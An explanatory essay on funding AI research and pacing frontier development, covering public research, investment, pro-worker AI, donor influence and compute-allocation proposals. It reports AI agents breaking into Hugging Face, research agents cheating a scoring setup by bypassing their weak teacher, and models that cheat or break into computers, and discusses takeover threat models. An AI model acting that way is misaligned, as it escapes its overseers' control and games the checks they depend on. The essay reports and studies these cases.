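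People who want more public AI research usually argue that universities can spend much less than companies and still do work that companies have little reason to do. The National AI Research Resource, NSF's computing scheme for researchers, began as a proposal to spend $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $430 million a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI is estimated to have spent on computing for research and training in 2024.

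Checking companies' claims is the clearest example. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face recognition systems had racial and gender biases. Brookings argues that academics can't do such work without access to companies' systems or the means to build their own. The work is still needed. Stanford HAI reports that independent tests do not always confirm developers' results, and that nearly all leading developers publish capability scores but many say little about safety or fairness.

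Companies can test their own models, but they may not like what their researchers find. Google opposed publication of a paper about the risks of large language models, and dismissed two leading ethics researchers, Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in the dispute that followed. Klinger and colleagues take this as a sign that companies have strong incentives to play down the weaknesses of the technology they sell. University researchers have biases too, and many receive money from AI companies, but a professor with a public grant has less to lose by publishing bad news. A government institute can also do this work, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, so the argument supports public research but doesn't show that universities should do all of it.

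Universities also train the people whom companies hire. A company that teaches someone to do research may lose that person to a rival the next year, so it has a reason to leave the teaching to others. Arrow called it a lucky accident that teaching and research go well together, because it means a society can pay for both in the same place. If companies hire too many professors, too few may remain to train the next generation, including the companies' own future staff. Brookings suggests extra money for professors' salaries, on the model of the Canada Research Chairs, and easier immigration for researchers.

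These arguments are strongest for impact research and for safety research that tests models. They are weaker for capability research, since companies already do much of it. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast might oppose public capability research altogether.

### Whether public money displaces private research

Companies already spend so much on AI that a government might end up paying for research they would have done anyway, or raising the pay of the same few researchers. Economists call this crowding out.

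The British biochemist Terence Kealey wants governments to stop funding science because he thinks industry and philanthropy would pay for the research society needs and manage it better. He argues that advocates of public science rely on a false theory, in which basic research leads to applied research and then to products. Nelson, in *A Science Funding Contrarian* (Issues in Science and Technology), grants that influential advocates used that theory, but calls Kealey's conclusion "particularly wrongheaded and dangerous". Arrow's argument requires only that people benefit from research they haven't paid for, so it doesn't depend on that theory.

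Companies can be patient investors. *R&D is a huge externality so why do markets do so much*, a post on an effective altruism forum, points out that even an owner about to retire has a reason to fund long-term research, because a buyer will pay more for a company with good prospects. But the buyer won't pay for benefits that go to rivals or the public, so this argument answers only the complaint that companies are short-sighted.

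A more serious objection is that public funding raises researchers' pay. If a government's grants raise total spending on AI researchers by 20 percent, and competition for staff raises their pay by 10 percent, the amount of research rises by only 9 percent. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that federal research spending had raised American scientists' pay significantly, especially in defence-related fields. He concluded that economists who ignored this might have overestimated the effect of research policy by 30 to 50 percent.

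Studies disagree about whether companies cut their own research when the government funds more. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 33 of these studies in 2000, and in about a third, public money replaced some private money. In *Heart of Darkness* (2000), David and Hall attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the kind of public spending and in how long researchers waited to measure its effects.

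Later work has been more favourable to public funding. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, examines changes in military research budgets because governments usually set these for reasons unrelated to companies' research plans. When government-funded research rose by 10 percent, companies increased their own research spending by about 5 percent. They hired more researchers rather than just paying existing ones more. Jones and Summers also cite evidence of high returns from additional grants by the US National Institutes of Health. One reason to expect such results, according to the National Research Council, is that open research can guide companies' own projects instead of competing with them.

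The effect of public research on corporate research seems to depend on what the public money buys. *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, found that large American companies did more research when universities trained more PhD scientists, and less when universities produced inventions of their own. Academic papers by themselves made little difference.

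None of these studies is about AI, where pay is unusually high and good researchers may be harder to find. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Funding doctoral students adds researchers to the field after several years, but a grant that lets a university outbid a company for a famous professor adds none, at least at first. Jones and Summers think there is plenty of untapped talent, because many people who could become inventors never come across the career, and others could immigrate.

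Crowding out also matters less if the goal is different research rather than more research. Suppose a grant persuades a researcher to leave a company's advertising team and test whether medical AI systems work as their makers claim. The number of researchers stays the same, but society gains if the new work is worth more than the old. Society would gain very little from a grant that paid a university to use a hundredth of the chips to repeat an experiment that a company had already run and kept secret.

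## The case that AI gets too much money, or money for the wrong work

Some critics of AI funding think investors have already put too much money into AI. Others say companies build AI to replace workers when they could build it to help them. Still others say fear of a future catastrophe draws money away from addressing harms that AI is already causing. Someone can hold any one of these views and reject the rest.

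### The investment boom

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October.

Companies are borrowing much of this money. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), the Bank of England estimated that AI infrastructure would cost more than $5 trillion over five years, and that about half would come from outside the companies building it. A year later the Bank estimated that large technology firms would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). With chipmakers and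 data-centre operators included, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

The Bank of England's financial policy committee describes this financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 26, 2026. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker's sales then look stronger than they would from outside demand alone, and if the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer.

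The committee was warning that losses in one place could spread to others, which is different from finding that companies have invested too much. It also said AI investment had supported global growth, but it has doubts about whether earnings will be enough to repay the loans. In July it pointed to "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", the broadcaster Radio Royal reported.

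So far there is little sign of a glut. In *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, Miller (2026) reports strong growth at both companies' cloud businesses, which rent out computing power. Microsoft did cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes this to late deliveries from suppliers. Strong cloud sales don't rule out a glut, though, because some of the biggest customers are AI start-ups that pay with investors' money.

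Society may still benefit even if investors lose money. Stanford HAI estimates that generative AI tools are worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, who often use them for free. If the four companies' equipment lasts five years, what they buy in 2026 would have to earn about $146 billion a year just to cover its price, before electricity, wages or any profit. The companies might never collect that much, even if their users gain more. (Comparing the two figures isn't a proper test, because many users live outside the United States and the companies also build data centres for other purposes.) Investors could also profit from systems that do a lot of damage to other people.

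### Too many data centres and too little research

Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips. It sets aside $7 billion of them to serve customers and $3 billion for research, and safety teams get 6 percent of the research share, or $180 million. If only half the expected customers turn up, the company has wasted $3.5 billion on chips that sit idle. Its safety teams may still have good experiments they can't run, and the case for giving them more computing power is stronger because the idle chips have no better use.

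If overinvestment in AI ended in a crash, AI companies might cut their research budgets along with everything else, and donors who hold AI shares would have less to give. So someone can think AI spending is a bubble and still want more safety research, preferably funded by sources that don't depend on the bubble.

The claim that AI gets too much money is more plausible for capability research. Stanford HAI finds that the leading models are now almost indistinguishable, which suggests that several companies are separately paying for much the same discoveries and keeping them secret. Some of that duplication is useful, since competition lowers prices and rivals may try different methods. But if a company spends $1 billion to find a training method that its rival found last year, society gains very little from the second discovery, even if the company gains a lot.

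AI may also take money and researchers from other sciences. NSF's total research funding has stayed flat while its technology directorate has grown and its older directorates have shrunk. Not all of the extra money went to AI, but when the total is flat, any increase for AI comes from another subject. The effect on staffing is harder to see. When a physicist leaves a university for an AI company, physics loses a career's work if the post stays empty, but much less if an equally good physicist was waiting to fill it.

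Higher interest rates are a less obvious cost. The Bank of England thinks that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. The US government owes its lenders roughly $30 trillion, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the rate it pays would eventually cost it $30 billion a year, more than three times NSF's budget. Research would have to compete with those payments for public money. However, AI also gives other scientists new tools. Stanford HAI reports that the best models do better than human chemists on average on one chemistry test.

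Critics of the AI boom who want to refute a claim of under-investment would have to show that the next dollar for a particular kind of research would do more good elsewhere, and the amount spent on data centres can't show that.

### Tools that replace workers and tools that help them

The economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that the market under-invests in AI that makes people's skills more valuable by letting them do more. They are less worried about how much companies spend than about the direction of their capability research.

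Two hypothetical AI tools for aircraft mechanics show how AI can lower or raise the value of a worker's training. The first gives instructions so detailed that someone without training can follow them, and its makers hope that robots will eventually do the rest. The second studies photographs and test data that a trained mechanic sends from the hangar, suggests what to check next and creates practice cases. An airline could use either to keep its planes flying, but the first makes a mechanic's training worthless, while the second makes it more valuable. In a real example from China, a delivery app added a chatbot that makes phone calls for drivers with hearing impairments. Those drivers had been getting more bad reviews than others, but with the chatbot, the gap closed and they began to outperform their colleagues.

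If such tools are good for productivity, companies should want them. Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons why they may not.

Automation can raise profits even when it lowers output. Suppose a company earns $100 million from a product, before wages, and pays $40 million in wages because its workers are hard to replace. The company could buy software that lets it hire almost anyone for the work. The software makes mistakes, so earnings before wages fall to $90 million, but wages fall to $20 million. The owners now keep $70 million instead of $60 million, though the company produces $10 million less.

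Taxes have the same effect, because the US tax code taxes hiring people much more heavily than buying software or equipment. Suppose a task costs $100 if a person does it and $110 if software does, and that taxes add 25 percent to the cost of the person and 5 percent to the cost of the software. The employer pays less for the software, $115.50 instead of $125, and chooses it even though it uses more resources.

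The largest AI developers already know how to sell automation software to big companies, and start-ups tend to build what those companies will buy. Many researchers also see the field's highest goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task at least as well as people. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, Unger and Narayanan (2026) agree that too much AI research aims at automation, and they blame the culture of computer science as well as economic incentives. Acemoglu said at an event, according to The Hamilton Project, that governments couldn't change this alone and that researchers inside the industry would need different priorities.

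Acemoglu returned to the subject in a July 2026 essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely in the next ten years. One of his examples is Dragon's 1997 speech recognition program, which grew out of DARPA's cancelled programme. It was about 95 percent accurate, but consumers got little from it for two decades because of company takeovers, poor marketing and compatibility problems. On this view, society may need more research on turning AI abilities into things people can use, and less on the abilities themselves. IANS's *AI discussion should focus on 'pro-worker' systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) quotes his call for "demonstration effects that prove the approach works".

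### The economists' replies

Joshua Gans, who also doubted Charles Jones's case for safety spending, thinks the definition of pro-worker AI contradicts itself. Experts are paid well partly because their expertise is scarce, so a tool that gives it to more people makes it less valuable. Gans points out that education has the same effect. People who could read did very well when few others could, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues accept part of this. They describe five types of technology and call only one clearly good for workers, the type that creates new tasks for people.

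Gans also doubts that anyone can tell in advance which tools will help. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up this objection and adds that a technology's effects depend on millions of decisions by businesses. An example from Acemoglu and colleagues illustrates the problem. An AI assistant for cleaners in the Pacific Northwest explains how to remove a stain and checks the finished work. They suspect that it differs little, technically, from the app Amazon uses to direct and dismiss delivery drivers. The employers want to use the technology for different purposes. An official reading a grant proposal could hardly know which of the two uses the research would lead to.

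Gans also objects that the proposed policies, which range from stronger copyright to looser professional licensing, don't follow from any particular market failure. That seems right for several of them but not for the tax proposal. Taxing labour and software equally would remove a known bias without requiring the government to guess which inventions will be good for workers.

The weakest part of the case is the evidence about what companies work on. Acemoglu and colleagues say that they rely on anecdotes and that no authoritative estimates exist. Companies may do a lot of research on tools for workers but call the tools something else.

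Recent evidence supports part of their argument and weakens the rest. Stanford HAI reports productivity gains of 14 to 26 percent in customer support and software development. Employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers has grown. That is what one would expect if AI replaces beginners and helps experienced workers. But the share of tasks that AI agents complete on a standard test of computer use has risen from 12 percent to about 66 percent. If agents keep improving at that speed, a tool that needs a skilled person beside it may soon be out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that AGI is probably distant and that society should prepare for several possible futures, including many without it.

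These arguments don't defeat the case for safety research or public research. Acemoglu and colleagues want more public money for studying how people and AI work together, since some combinations do worse than either the person or the machine alone. They note that the US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research from 2022 to 2024, which they think is enough to influence the field. Their argument would count against safety research only if both kinds of research had to share a budget and a dollar did more good when spent studying worker tools, which they don't try to show.

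### Present harms and extreme risks

Timnit Gebru, who founded her own research institute after Google dismissed her, has made the best-known case that talk of human extinction draws attention from harms that are already happening. In 2023, an open letter called for a pause in AI development because of future dangers. Gebru and three other researchers replied that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power, and that regulation should deal with those practices. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which she wrote with the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that a builder can test a system made for one purpose, but nobody can say what tests a system meant to do everything should pass. Gebru and Torres would therefore rather fund narrow systems than try to make general ones safe.

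Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes a similar charge against company executives. She says they are getting rich while the public debates apocalypse and ignores data centres and AI weapons. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares the situation to a hypothetical approach to drone safety in which governments pay bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might one day fly drones at people, but don't pay aviation experts to study collisions with passenger jets. The comparison works only if AI catastrophe is about as unlikely as drone-flying dogs, which is disputed.

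Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that the danger from AI is smaller than many safety researchers believe. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the world over decades, about as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt inventions and to trust them with important decisions. That would give people time to notice problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to multiplying the harm of a possible disaster by its probability when nobody knows whether the probability is above zero. They would rather spend on resilience, such as stronger computer security, which helps whether the attacker is a criminal or an escaped AI. But they also want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty about AI's risks, so they favour a different mix of safety and impact research, and probably more of both.

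The events of 2026 make it harder to separate AI's present harms from its future ones. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a loss of control that did real damage to the company. Acemoglu, who dislikes talk of superintelligence, suspects that such agents are what he calls "distorted intelligence", systems that meet their training targets by means nobody authorised. Gans (2026) replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that safety researchers have worried about this for years, and that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. Acemoglu wants to confine AI to safe uses, while Gans fears that this would stop useful experiments. Both take the break-in seriously, and doing so doesn't require believing that AI will kill everyone.

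The break-in weakens the claim that research on controlling AI has no use today. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who could call it a security failure that better engineering would prevent. Stanford HAI also counted 362 AI incidents of all kinds in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, though some of the increase may come from better reporting.

### Whether one worry drives out another

If news about extreme AI risks makes people care less about present harms, the criticism that such news is a distraction has some force even when the extreme risks are real. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, and others read headlines about its present effects or its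 benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned participants much more than catastrophe did.

This is good evidence about the public's short-term reactions to headlines. It doesn't show the effect of years of such news, and it measured worry, while the dispute is about money. A foundation has a fixed budget, a legislature has limited time, and a student can write only one thesis, so any of them might neglect one subject for another even if the public worries about both. The British government made such a choice in 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks, including crime and national security.

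With private donors, it is harder to show that one cause took money from another. Dustin Moskovitz's foundation also supports causes unrelated to AI, so a dollar it withheld from safety research might go to malaria nets instead of a study of biased hiring software. A critic would need evidence of where the money would otherwise have gone. Even then, the complaint that present harms get too little study is itself a claim that impact research is underfunded.

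### The influence of donors

Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses a few rich people of creating the appearance of a broad movement. She lists hundreds of groups that want strict rules on advanced AI or a halt to it, and traces much of their money to a small circle that includes Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, and Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her work to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. Sacks and Gebru both criticise these donors, but Gebru wants stricter rules for AI companies, while Sacks wanted looser ones.

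Estimates of the money vary widely. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article that gives a $5.9 billion total for a network centred on Moskovitz's foundation, and calls the article deceptive. Another figure in the article, $611 million, combines gifts to political candidates with grants to safety organisations. Totals like these can't show how much research the donors fund.

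Sacks's conclusion is also weak because much of the distrust concerns jobs, and people can worry about their wages without a campaign about extinction. Stanford HAI reports that only 23 percent of the American public expects AI to be good for how people do their jobs, compared with 73 percent of experts.

Weiss-Blatt's concern about research is more serious. If most grants for a subject come from a few people who share a view, researchers have a reason to choose questions those people like, and if the donors are wrong, nobody may fund the work that would correct them. But this doesn't show that the findings are false or the research useless, as she would need to do to defeat the claim that safety research needs more money. People with other funding have reached some of the same conclusions. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is mostly publicly funded, studies how to keep AI under human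 control, and the Bank of England says that recent incidents have illustrated how hard this is.

Donors could also bias the research in the opposite direction. A funder whose wealth comes from AI might avoid research that would give governments grounds to stop AI development. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving defends philanthropy by arguing that it can act before regulators do. A charity he funds joined the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the technology news site TNW counts that investigation as evidence for his argument. More public funding would make researchers less dependent on these donors and increase total spending on safety research.

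## The case that safety research lacks time more than money

Money can pay for more safety experiments, but it can't always make them finish sooner. Suppose researchers need six months to find a fault in a new AI model, understand it and test a remedy. If companies release a much stronger model every year, the remedy is ready before the next release, but if they release one every three months, two newer models are in use by then. Doubling the budget might let the researchers study two faults at once, but each could still take six months. People who hold this view want companies to slow capability research so that safety research can keep up.

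### Amodei's argument

Amodei thinks proposals to slow AI down made little sense when people first discussed them in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models sometimes cheat and break into computers, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers use it well. If he is right, a much larger safety budget in 2023 would have bought less than its advocates hoped, because the systems that most needed study did not exist yet.

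He wants the slowdown now because AI has improved much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly by helping to build its own successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly but were more capable could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some evidence of the acceleration. By May 2026 the company's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that AI let people produce about four times as much, and the company suspects this was also too high.

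Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside every leading AI company. He also proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He does not want to stop training models.

### The open letter and Anthropic's two weeks

Many people in the industry had already asked for the means to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published by employees of the leading AI companies on July 28, 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026). They included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub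 Pachocki. The total had reached 1,324 when the software developer Simon Willison wrote about the letter.

The letter's signatories wanted the option of a slowdown but did not call for an immediate one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this helped the letter win so many signatures. He also quotes a count from the first evening, when about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter shows that many senior people are worried, but most employees of these companies did not sign it. Pachocki has since gone further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his view that no company has solved the problems of aligning and monitoring its models well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer.

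*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI. Anthropic also made two voluntary changes. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more. Anthropic also will not use a model that advances the frontier for capability research for 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

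Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait almost absurdly short, and supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate today's AI from a far more dangerous kind. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

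### A cap on capability research

Dean and Larsen would slow progress by limiting the share of a company's chips that can go to capability research. Their audited disclosures of computing power would show whether the company was obeying the limit. They illustrate the idea with an imaginary company:

| Use of the company's chips | No cap | Cap of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
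| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Safety and other non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Dean and Larsen estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI so fast that people can't keep up, by about a year. They think a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. They published the plan quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they are not very confident in any one detail.

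A regulator could more simply delay only the largest training runs, which are hard to hide. But researchers could keep finding better methods in small experiments, and models would then improve suddenly once large training runs resumed. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this a "software overhang" and warns that China might steal the unused methods in the meantime. Lifland also argues that auditors must account for all of a company's chips, because otherwise it could do forbidden research on the rest.

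In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested requiring a company to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Their plan avoids having to define safety research by making the company publish nearly all the code and results from the 25 percent, so it would have little reason to use those chips to get ahead of its rivals. They also discuss limiting the risk itself, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe a month. A company that stayed just within that limit for a year would run a risk of about 11 percent.

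### When slowing down reduces danger

Gan calculates how much a slowdown would help, and what customers would lose by it. The model covers an 18-month period that begins with AI that can automate programming and ends with AI that outperforms the best human experts. The company starts with half of its computing power in capability research and 5 percent in safety research, and the rest serves customers. Gan writes the danger that people lose control of AI in a given month as:

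danger = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

- h is the danger of having models of the present strength in use for a month.
- k is the danger of making models stronger by one step, and the pace is the number of steps in a month.
- S is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever researchers add 0.69 to S, they halve the danger in every later month.

Slower capability research gives S more time to grow before each stronger model arrives, but it also means more months at each level, and so more exposure to h. The number of steps, and the danger k that comes with each, stays the same. If safety researchers learned nothing, a slowdown would therefore increase the total danger. With the productivity that Gan assumes for safety research, the extra knowledge far outweighs the extra exposure. If safety research were less than about a sixth that productive, slower capability research would by itself make a catastrophe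 more likely. So even someone who is sure advanced AI is dangerous should support pacing only if they expect researchers to learn a fair amount in the time gained.

### Whose chips safety research should get

If a company takes chips from customers for safety research, customers lose service but every new model still arrives on schedule. Taking the chips from capability research instead reduces the danger by about 25 percent more, because safety knowledge has longer to grow. But each percentage point of computing power the company moves this way delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, so customers wait that much longer for the chips that capability research will then free.

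Gan compares the two sources by the danger removed per unit of service that customers lose:

| Source of the extra chips | Customers can use all the freed chips | Customers can use none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Capability research | 0.062 | 0.111 |

In the first case the chips should come from customers, and in the second from capability research. The two sources are equally good if customers could use 63.5 percent of the company's chips after capability research ended.

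This threshold depends on how much the company spends on capability research, because a large programme barely slows down when it loses a few chips. If capability research has more than about 64 percent of the chips, the extra chips should come from it, no matter how many customers could use. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at most 27 percent of its spending on computing served paying customers. Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capability research rather than ration its customers further. That is probably right, but the other 73 percent also covers free users and the company's own use of its models, so research alone may be below 64 percent.

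Large cuts to capability research cause fairly short delays in this model. If the company halves the chips for capability research, the pace falls only to 71 percent of what it was, because Gan assumes that the pace depends on the square root of computing power. The company's total stock of chips doubles every six months, which makes up for part of the cut, so the 18 months become about 22. Under the same assumptions, cutting capability research from two-thirds of the chips to 15 percent would cause a delay of about nine months, close to Dean and Larsen's estimate of a year.

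Safety research also does more good if the company does it early. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months, the company can keep safety research at 14.8 percent of its chips throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If the company concentrates the extra safety research near the start, with the same total loss to customers, the probability falls to 51 percent. Under this plan, the company starts with more than a third of its chips in safety research and is back at 5 percent by the time models are halfway to their final level. Knowledge gained early protects against all the danger still to come, and customers lose less at the start, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

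Amodei's remark about bacteria supports the opposite view. If researchers learn much more from stronger models, they have a reason to save some of their effort for later. In Gan's model, this could outweigh the advantages of starting early only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the 18 months.

### What the fall from 75 to 51 percent assumes

The fall amounts to removing about half of the danger that would otherwise build up over the 18 months. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland, Dean and Larsen work. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 percent, a number also based on the group's judgment rather than on the results of real safety research. The model shows how a company should use its chips if safety research works about this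 well, but because it assumes that effect, it can't be evidence that safety research works.

Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because the final AI is under control and helps to align its successors. In a version where the danger continues, keeping the shares constant leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe. The model also has only one company, so no rival reacts to the slowdown, and it assumes that a regulator can see how the company uses its chips and can enforce the plan.

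### Whether money can buy faster research

If AI agents can do safety research, money can buy some of the time that Amodei wants. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that progress in alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is "bottlenecked by human researchers", with more promising ideas than people to try them. So they gave nine copies of Claude the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. People will face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

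They scored each method from 0 to 1. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they reached 0.97.

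The agents' work cost about $18,000. At $300,000 a year, two people's wages and expenses for seven eight-hour days come to about $17,000, so the agents got a far better result for roughly the same money. (Neither sum includes the work of designing the problem and checking the results.)

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' methods worked on other tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, about twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at programming. These tests all used small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products, they found no significant improvement. They tried only one method in one simple form, so a better attempt might succeed.

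The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. The researchers had to look for such entries to catch and disqualify them. Anthropic says the problem it picked is unusually well suited to automation because a computer can score every attempt. Nobody has a similar score for whether a model would behave well after gaining real power. For problems of that kind, people still have to design good tests and judge the results, and running more agents may give them more to check.

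More recent agents may need less help. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what they would have done next. The best model of November 2025 made a better choice than the researchers 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. The results show improvement, but they don't show that the models have better judgment than people in general, because these were moments when people had done badly.

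The same agents can speed up capability research, where success is often easier to measure. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model rewrites a small AI's training program to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. If AI makes capability research five times as fast but safety research only three times as fast, then by the time any given model arrives, researchers will have done 40 percent less safety work than they would have without AI.

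### How much money the field can absorb

McAleese's counts imply that the number of technical safety researchers grew about 26 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. If donors doubled their spending in one year while the number of researchers grew at that rate, spending per researcher would rise by nearly 60 percent. The extra money could buy computing power and research agents, which would help if researchers lack the means to run good experiments. It could also just raise the same researchers' pay. Newcomers need time to learn and experienced people to teach them, so a large budget can achieve more if spending starts several years before dangerous systems arrive than if it is all spent in the last few months.

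This limits what sudden increases in funding can do, but it doesn't show that present budgets are large enough. Mowshowitz supports pacing and also thinks that AI companies are "massively underinvesting" in alignment, to the point of harming their own interests. A company can give safety researchers chips it already owns without waiting for more people to graduate.

Extra safety research can also shorten the time available for it, if it makes models more capable. The nine agents' problem is an example, because a method that gets more out of a strong model despite poor teaching could also improve a product. Gan examines a regulator who has to fix how a company divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. If safety research doesn't advance capability, fixing the shares too soon adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. If it does, the increase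 can be nearly 6 points. In that case, customers get better models sooner and lose less service than the regulator had allowed for. A regulator who had known this would have required more safety research.

A cap like Dean and Larsen's deals with part of this problem, because it counts mixed work toward the limit on capability research. Publishing the results, as Lifland and colleagues propose, removes the company's private advantage but gives any new capability to everyone, including foreign rivals.

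### Rivals and China

A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to one that doesn't. An agreement among companies would avoid this, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace AI development. But competition law may forbid such an agreement, which is one reason Amodei says companies need the government's support.

China is the harder case. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and that their main advantage is a large lead in computing power. Gan's scenario limits any delay to 12 months, based on the AI Futures Project's view that a rival would need about a year to catch up. If that view is right and China kept its present pace, the year Dean and Larsen hope to gain would use up the entire American lead.

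Lifland and colleagues reply that China would slow down as well. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones and may steal American methods, so they would have less to copy. If a year's delay in the United States caused six months' delay in China, the American lead would shrink by six months instead of twelve. But nobody has measured how much China depends on American progress, and that dependence may change as Chinese companies make more discoveries of their own.

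### Companies that police themselves

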